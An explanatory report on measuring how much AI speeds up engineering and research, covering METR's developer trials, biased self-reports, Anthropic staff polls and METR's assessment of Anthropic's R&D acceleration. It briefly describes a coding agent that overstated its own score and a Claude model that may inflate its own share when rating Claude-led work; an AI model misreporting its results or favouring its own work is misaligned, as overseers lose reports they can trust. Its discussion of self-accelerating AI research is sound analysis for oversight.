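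5. Run both versions on the same fresh tasks and apply the threshold for that test. With a 2.5% threshold and versions that differ on 10% of the tasks, detecting a two-point gain takes about 2,000 tasks. At ten minutes per attempt, that is roughly 650 hours of agent time.
6. Return only the verdict. After a rejection, restore the old instructions, tools, tests and memory together. The agent then gets little help in understanding what went wrong.
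7. Count every confirmation test, including failures, and compare the current version with the original from time to time on newly collected tasks. These checks use tasks that could have served to test another candidate.

Even a well-designed gate will reject some good changes. If it has an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain, it will reject one in five changes that bring such a gain. With the same 7,700 tasks per version, it would reject about two-thirds of the changes that bring a one-point gain. If the agent mostly finds small improvements, the owners could combine several and test them together. The total gain would be easier to detect, but a harmful change could be accepted along with the useful ones.

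## Asking people whether the AI made them more productive

An acceptance gate compares two versions of an agent on tasks that run without people, so it doesn't measure whether the engineers who work with the agent get more done. The easiest way to find out is to ask them. A *self-report* is a person's own estimate of how much an AI system helped. Unlike people who rate answers for training, who can see both answers, someone who reports a speed-up has done the work only once, with the AI, and has to imagine how long it would have taken without it.

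Self-reports are a measuring instrument, so researchers can test them in cases where they also measure the true effect.

### A trial with experienced developers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran such a test with the AI tools available from February to June 2025. The study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

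The trial worked like this:

1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix or features to add.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and noted how long it took, including any changes after a colleague's review.
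5. At the end of the study, the developer estimated how much AI had changed the time needed.

The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so they couldn't favor AI by choosing easier tasks for it. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

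The table applies the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

AI slowed the developers down by 19%, but after the study they believed it had saved them 20% of their time. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers' estimate of a time saving is well outside that range.

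The developers also reported the measured times themselves, so people can evidently report some things about their work. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, so they knew roughly which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about the difference AI made. Nobody can observe that difference on a single task, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI.

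Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The recordings showed that with AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Easier work may feel quicker, which could help explain why developers mistakenly believed AI had sped them up, but the trial didn't test this.

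The result applies to experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well. Becker and colleagues note that it is consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The evidence about self-reports may stay relevant longer than the evidence about the tools, but it also comes from only 16 people. They believed they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI but were actually working 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Nobody knows whether other people using newer tools make an error of the same size, so dividing later self-reports by 1.5 may not correct them.

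### Why the follow-up was inconclusive

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the raw results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they didn't trust them.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
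| Ten developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even on half of their tasks, and some refused to take part for that reason. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

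Holding back tasks can hide even a very large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and the other two take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Across all ten, AI cuts the average time from 5.6 hours to 2, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

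One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw figures showed, but how much larger is unclear. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the data as suggesting that recent models materially speed developers up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and a still modest 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The speed-up may have been different on the tasks that developers held back, because they expected AI to help most with those.

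Developers' reluctance to give up AI is a kind of self-report. It shows that they value the tools, but not necessarily that the tools make them faster, since many participants in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down.

### What staff at Anthropic report

Anthropic employees have reported far larger gains. The company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes its tests of the model, included a Slack poll of 130 people that gave a productivity gain of about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what that figure means and how far the company endorses it. Taken literally, the figure would mean that AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. But an employee who only meant that some programming jobs now took a quarter of the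 time could have given the same answer.

By October 2026 the estimates were higher still. In informal Slack polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model put themselves at around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the figure as "up to" 12 times, which would make it a maximum and not an average.)

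The polls became public through METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae reports that METR considered them very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as a faster company. METR looked at surveys and interviews alongside benchmark evidence of acceleration, but thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes it calling the staff's reports "challenging to interpret".

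The doubling might still be informative if staff exaggerated equally both times, like the coding agent that always overestimated its score by 18 tasks. But there is little reason to expect a constant bias in informal polls. Different people may have answered each time, and staff who had heard that the new model was much better may have raised their estimates.

### A survey designed to rule something out

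METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May 2026. Anthropic had asked 16 staff members whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic wasn't asking how productive the model made them, but the faults METR identified could make either kind of survey unreliable.

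The sample was small. If Anthropic had drawn 16 people at random and all of them had said no, up to 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, at a 95% confidence level.

The answer options were also too coarse. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 45% chance had to tick the same box as one who saw none. A claim that the risk is very low depends on telling those two employees apart. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

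The framing may have encouraged low answers too. The survey's title named the capability threshold at issue, and its introduction said that staff's answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached it. The heading of the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and a description of how much each person had used the model.

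Five of the 16 initially gave an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, although it had only summaries of the conversations. But checking just the high answers can only lower the total. Some of the other 11 might also have misunderstood the question, and nobody asked them.

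Other evidence, including its own tests of the model, led METR to agree with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Even a careful respondent may answer a different question from the one the researchers meant. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the *speed* and *value* of their work. For speed, the workers estimated how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI; for value, they estimated how much more useful their work had become to them, their team or their leadership.

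METR gives an example in which AI makes someone much faster but may add little value. Someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the person can truthfully claim to be 3.9 times as fast. But without AI the person would never have built the website, and might hardly have missed it.

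The median answer was that AI multiplied respondents' speed by 3 and the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, depending on how METR worded the question. Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. This is a reason to treat the survey answers with caution, though it doesn't prove them wrong, because the two groups did different work.

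METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two measures of value. It could see what two of them had published, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the claims of two more. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

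METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have corrected for the bias they knew about from the trial, or corrected too much. The sample also had a serious weakness, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

### From part of the work to all of it

Suppose an engineer's estimate is correct, and AI makes part of the work 12 times as fast. The effect on the whole depends on how much of the work that part made up. If a share $p$ of the original working time becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the total becomes faster by a factor of

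$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $s = 12$, a job that took 100 hours now takes 40 + 5 = 45 hours, so the work is 2.2 times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 4 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.7 | 10 |

In the middle row, tripling the speedup from 4 times to 12 times raises the total by only about a fifth. Beyond that point, extending AI to more of the work helps much more than speeding up the same part again.

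The formula uses the share of time the work took *before* AI, but a survey can easily collect the share it takes now. In the example, the engineer now spends 5 of 45 hours, or 11%, on the part that AI speeds up. If an engineer instead spends 60% of the time on such work today, and all of it would have taken 12 times as long by hand, the formula doesn't apply and the overall speedup is 7.6 times. "AI makes 60% of my work 12 times faster" could therefore mean an overall speedup of 2.2 or 7.6 times, and the larger figure counts work that nobody would have done by hand, like the website.

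The same calculation applies to a whole company. If researchers finish their part sooner but still have to wait for experiments to run or for a decision about what to try next, the company speeds up by less than they do. The formula can also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When programming takes less time, researchers may replace some careful planning with quick trials.

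### Counting code and releases

Records of output don't depend on anyone's memory. One common measure is *merged* code, meaning changes a project has accepted into its shared version. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, this increase implies that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree.

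The answer depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. One common economic model multiplies code and other work together, each raised to the power of its share of the effort. If coding is half of the effort, eight times as much code gives $8^{1/2}$, or 2.8 times as much research. If coding is a fifth, it gives 1.5 times as much. A reader commenting on Kwa's note considers the extreme case where each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. If that other work took half the time at first, useful code could at most double, however fast programming became. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that much of it was wasted.

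Kwa's assumption about conciseness is also doubtful. In METR's 2025 trial, developers produced 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, although the work took longer. Someone counting lines would have concluded that AI was helping. Becker and colleagues make a similar point about earlier field studies, which found gains of 14% to 51% in measures such as lines of code and changes submitted. People can write longer code, or split one change into three, without achieving more.

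Counting merged changes is better than counting lines, because somebody has to accept each change. One of METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written fixes that passed a benchmark's tests. But reviewers may lower their standards when changes arrive faster than they can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company with a mandate to double output, where review became the bottleneck. A mandate also gives engineers a reason to optimise the count itself, which is only a proxy for productivity, much as a policy optimises a reward model.

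A count of software releases leaves out code that never reaches users. It is also slower to respond, and it gives a minor update the same weight as a major one. More releases may bring little benefit if few people install them. Downloads or continued use would be closer measures of value, but they also depend on advertising and competitors. Neither releases nor usage helps much in measuring work on internal research code, which a company may never release.

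METR's Amy Deng estimated an upper limit on the time AI saved METR's technical staff, using 5,305 transcripts of their work with coding agents. Transcripts show what the agent did, but someone still has to estimate how long the task would have taken a person without AI, and whether anyone would have done it at all.

### How to ask better

The coding agent's owners can easily improve a survey by asking about specific tasks. "How long did you spend on this bug, and how long would it have taken without the agent?" is easier to answer than "How much more productive are you?" They should ask separately whether the engineer would have done the task at all without the agent. METR also recommends asking managers, who may better judge the value of a team's work.

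Engineers should write down how long they expect each task to take with and without the agent before they start, so they can't later adjust their memory to fit their opinion of the agent. These forecasts also make a later trial more precise, because the analysis can account for which tasks were harder from the start. In METR's first trial, simply comparing average times gave a slowdown of 34%, and adjusting for forecast difficulty reduced it to 19%.

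The owners could then time a random sample of tasks and flip a coin for each one to decide whether engineers may use the agent. Suppose engineers estimate that the agent makes them twice as fast, but on the sampled tasks it saves only 20% of their time, which makes them 1.25 times as fast. For similar tasks, the owners can read "twice as fast" as 1.25 times, just as they could read the agent's "95%" confidence as 65%. They would have to repeat the check when the agent changes, because the engineers' error may change too.

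Whoever runs the study should draw the sample from the full list of upcoming work, so that engineers can't choose which tasks to submit, and record every refusal. Suppose engineers refuse 10 of 50 tasks, and the agent saves an average of 20% on the other 40. The average saving across all 50 is 16% if the agent would have saved nothing on the refused tasks, and 34% if it would have saved 90% on each of them. The study's results should include this full range, which widens quickly as refusals increase.

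Precise estimates are expensive to get. METR's first trial took about 490 hours of work, which would cost about $74,000 at $150 an hour, and its confidence interval was still 37 percentage points wide. Halving that width would take roughly four times as many tasks, and more developers too. METR is considering short, intensive trials with higher pay, which might reduce refusals. It is also considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks, so that people can't choose their own. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would prevent developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

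Engineers are less likely to refuse if the coin flip chooses between the old version of the agent and the new one, since they have an AI either way. The owners can also hide which version each engineer has, so that expectations of the new one don't affect the answers. Such a trial can't measure how much the engineers gain from AI in total, but the owners don't need to know that to choose between two versions.

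## Checking a laboratory's claim that its AI speeds up its research

Faster engineers don't necessarily make a faster company, so a laboratory that says AI is speeding up its research needs evidence about its models as well as its staff. METR looked for such evidence in its November 2026 assessment, which made Anthropic's staff polls public, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

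### What METR measured

The main public evidence is a capability index. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model an ability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, chosen so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones:

$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

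Here $a$ describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model, with the benchmark as the AI model's opponent. It lets researchers compare two AI models tested on different benchmarks.

Anthropic has its own version of the index, AECI. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before. If they used to gain 10 points a year, they would now gain 19. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, which doesn't make the models twice as capable.

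An index like this comes closer to measuring research speed than a count of lines of code does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the company's eightfold rise in lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

The estimate depends heavily on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. thezvi points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

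### The rate before October 2025

The figure of 1.9 is a ratio, so either a slow early period or a fast recent one raises it. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. In the example, if the models had really been gaining 13.6 points a year instead of 10, the same 19 points would give a ratio of 1.4. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Their scores would then exaggerate their models' ability and be a poor standard for judging Anthropic's progress.

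The ratio also depends on the starting date. If someone picks the date where a noisy series bends most, the bend will usually look larger than it really is, just as the top scorer among 20 equally good agents looks better than the rest by chance. A reader should therefore check whether the ratio stays similar when the date moves by a few months.

### How uncertain the figure is

The published ranges describe different kinds of uncertainty. The last column converts each figure into months of progress at the earlier rate.

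| Figure | What it describes | Earlier progress made in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate from the index | 23 months |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 18 to 34 months |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Estimates from other ways of doing the analysis | 13 to 35 months |
| 1.4 | The estimate with all developers' models | 17 months |
| 1.3 to 3 | METR's judgement from all its evidence | 16 to 36 months |

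The confidence interval accounts for chance variation, but it is reliable only if the analysis is sound. The next range covers the results of other reasonable choices of analysis, and at its lower end there is hardly any acceleration. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR varied its statistical methods, benchmarks and selection of models, and that almost every version still gave a figure of around two. A result of 1.1 is therefore unusual, although the best analysis could still produce it.

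METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the truth were near either end of the range from 1.3 to 3, which isn't a confidence interval. Its team disagreed, and "about twice" is the view of most of those who worked on the project.

### One large model or a faster laboratory

Rodriguez thinks the philosopher Toby Ord has made the strongest sceptical case. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Once Ord allows for the jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

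In the example, if 5 of the year's 19 points came from the jump, the other 14 came from ordinary progress, which is 1.4 times the old rate of 10 a year. If Ord is right, the models should gain about 14 points the following year unless there is another jump, but if the whole acceleration is lasting, they should gain 19 or more.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers the same explanation for the Mythos jump. It cites leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's previous best, but finds no reliable estimates of the computing power used. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to its own internal benchmarks, which would raise their scores above those an outsider would measure.

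METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This weakens Ord's case but may not refute it. Compute can grow at a steady average rate and still arrive in large steps, and one such step soon after October 2025 would make the later period look faster.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That may well be true, but the public would have to give up an objection it can check because of unpublished evidence. The economist Karthik Tadepalli gave a more useful reply by testing the finding on public data. He expected to cast doubt on it, but the results convinced him.

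### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A laboratory's research could also speed up because it hired more people, found better data or had a good idea. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls this guess very uncertain.

The percentage is easy to misread. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without that contribution would be 1.2 times the old one. AI then multiplies it by

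$$\frac{2}{1.2} \approx 1.7$$

and not by 2. With METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives anything from 1.2 to 2.1. Researchers were also using AI before October 2025, so none of these figures compares today's laboratory with one that has no AI at all.

One piece of evidence for AI's role is that the scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR itself thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

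Interviews support the same view. One researcher said that being able to give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked had led to promising directions. But the timing and the interviews would look much the same if AI had caused half of the acceleration, and Anthropic redacted most of its reasoning for the 80% figure.

Comparing similar teams that received a new model at different times would provide better evidence. If Anthropic chose the order at random and measured the teams' results, it could separate the model's effect from the effects of other changes in the same months. The trial would miss benefits that spread between teams, and it would slow some teams down by delaying their access to the model.

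### Tasks that are easy to score

METR limits its main conclusion to "well-specified tasks", such as a programming problem with a correct answer. The index uses tasks that a program or another model can mark, and self-improvement has worked best on such tasks. If Anthropic's training has concentrated on them, the index could rise quickly while planning, judgement and other work without clear answers improved much less.

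The index can also understate progress. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and $a = 1$. Gaining one unit of ability raises a score of 50 to 73, but raises a score of 95 only to 98. A gain of three tasks is hard to tell from luck, and a few faulty tasks can hide it completely.

A small rise in reliability can also make a large practical difference. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a job of 50 independent steps 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 61% of the time.

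In its list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR says that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR gives the example of mathematics, where scores haven't accelerated much but AI has begun to help with problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

These errors would affect the ratio only if they were larger in one period than in the other. For example, an index that always missed half of the progress would still give the right ratio.

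### "Not yet" a factor of two

The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have better protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development. The threshold was fairly new, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated one among the changes since the previous report.

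In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added there that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of two.

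METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to NDTV, METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's wording was literally consistent with its central estimate, and it had a reason not to round up because it believed the estimate was too high. But an estimate of 1.97 can't show that the true figure is below two. METR's later estimate from the index illustrates how imprecise such a measure can be. The estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is read loosely as a range of probabilities, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above two.

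An acceptance gate has the same problem, which the company can fix by deciding in advance which error is worse. If a missed warning is worse than a false alarm, the company should act unless the figure is clearly below two. If a false alarm is worse, it can wait until the figure is clearly above two. If the threshold specifies only the number two, the company can choose between these rules after seeing the results.

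Part of the disagreement may also come from different meanings of "faster". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison with the same research done without AI, while METR's index compares the company's pace with its own past pace. If AI multiplied the pace by 1.7 and other causes multiplied it by a further 1.2, the pace would have doubled, but AI alone would not have doubled it.

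METR had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report, both for the staff survey described earlier and for missing the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research without reaching the capability the report was meant to rule out. In November, METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

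On 5 November, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock-market launch, that it has crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company says it is evaluating the implications.

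### Who did the rating, and what Anthropic withheld

METR's staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment from Anthropic, but accepted free use of its models. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records, staff numbers and spending on AI agents.

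METR's judgement was more independent than its data. Anthropic supplied the scores, and two of its researchers spent substantial time collecting and analysing data and commenting on METR's work. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. The company also has conflicting interests, since rapid progress appeals to investors but crossing the threshold brings costly obligations.

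Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, but METR was allowed to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

McCandlish calls the redactions a trade-off. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks that worry METR worse. The concern is plausible, since a method that doubles one laboratory's pace might do the same for its rivals. But it also gives a company a reason to hide its strongest evidence of danger, and the public can't tell which redactions were necessary.

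METR says the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Other reviewers might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same documents.

A second evaluator could therefore check the result without publishing the details, by seeing the same material under the same secrecy rules and writing down its estimate before reading METR's. Agreement would be informative, although both groups could still make the same mistake because they would rely on the same data and the same Anthropic researchers. thezvi proposes that the US Congress subpoena the full report, so that the company would no longer choose who reads it.

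### When Claude rates Claude's share of the work

Anthropic also publishes its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, which sorts the company's AI research by how much of it Claude does. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. Anthropic reported that under 1% of the work was at this level in February 2026 and 26% in August.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings, as the company acknowledges. A model that favours its own work could classify a project as led by Claude when a person made the important decisions. Suppose 15% of the work is really led by Claude. If the rating model recognises 90% of that work, but also counts 15% of everything else as led by Claude, it will report

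$$0.90 \times 15\% + 0.15 \times 85\% \approx 26\%$$

The February figure is some evidence against this explanation. If the same model had rated February's work with the same error rate, it would have reported at least 15% then too. The error could still have grown, because by August there may have been far more projects in which Claude did most of the work and a person made a few crucial choices. Anthropic could estimate the error by having people from outside the research teams rate a random sample without seeing Claude's ratings.

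Even if the 26% figure is correct, it doesn't show how much human work Claude has replaced. Claude's share would also rise if it ran many cheap experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried. Those experiments may be valuable, but the share doesn't measure their value. METR's interviews suggest that the 26% doesn't include the most important work. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the main parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers see early signs of this.

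thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is nearly complete by the end of that year. The February and August figures alone support a wide range of dates. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve, which is often used for the spread of a technology, passes 50% in October 2026 and 95% by about March 2027. Neither curve allows for the possibility that the remaining work is the hardest to automate.

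### Research judged by the original authors

A laboratory's claim would be easier to judge if its agents carried out whole research projects and experts assessed the results. For example, the laboratory could give its agents research questions from unpublished papers, so that they couldn't have learned the answers in training, and then ask the papers' authors to judge the agents' work. This is called a *shadow evaluation*, because the agents follow a project that people have done separately.

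The authors' verdicts could reveal weaknesses that an index of well-specified tasks misses. An agent might write the programs and run the experiments, which are fairly easy to check, and still not produce research that an expert accepts.

Two projects would be too few, however, because agents that succeeded on 78% of such questions would still fail on both of two randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time. The authors might also judge harshly any approach that differed from their own. And AI could speed up research a lot even if agents failed on whole projects. METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI that assists researchers, who still choose the questions and discard bad results.

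### When acceleration would sustain itself

AI can double the pace of research once without starting the runaway process that Good imagined. Better models speed up research, but the easiest improvements usually come first, so later ones take more work. Whether the acceleration continues depends on which effect is stronger.

Suppose that progress which used to take a year now takes six months. Each such step makes researchers $m$ times as fast, and makes the next step $h$ times as much work. If step $n$ takes a time $t_n$, the next one takes

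$$t_{n+1} = t_n \times \frac{h}{m}$$

| Speed gained per step, $m$ | Extra work per step, $h$ | Months for each of the next four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 6.0, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 6.0, 7.5, 9.4, 11.7 |

AI speeds up research in all three rows, but the acceleration sustains itself only in the first. The pattern in that row can't continue forever, since it would fit an unlimited number of steps into 30 months. At some point the gain per step must shrink or the extra work must grow.

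Limited computing power is one likely cause, because faster researchers still need chips for their experiments. Suppose research labour and computing power are multiplied together, as in the earlier model for code, and each counts for half. If the supply of computing stays fixed, AI must make labour four times as productive to double the pace of research and sixteen times as productive to quadruple it. This may be one reason why staff can report much larger gains than the index shows. METR likewise says that, before seeing the evidence, it would find a marked acceleration surprising, because it expects diminishing returns and the need for more computing to limit progress.

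METR found no significant shortage of computing, data or ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. It also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which would fit the first row.

Rodriguez describes what could happen if the acceleration keeps growing. Two years' worth of progress would take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. This assumes that the pace doubles with every two years' worth of progress. Anthropic has had at most one such doubling so far, and METR thinks causes other than AI helped to start it.

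To tell the rows apart, a laboratory would have to record how long each equal gain takes and how much staff time and computing it uses. The difference would show up slowly, because the pace in the first row rises by 25% from one step to the next, which is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around an estimate based on a year of scores.
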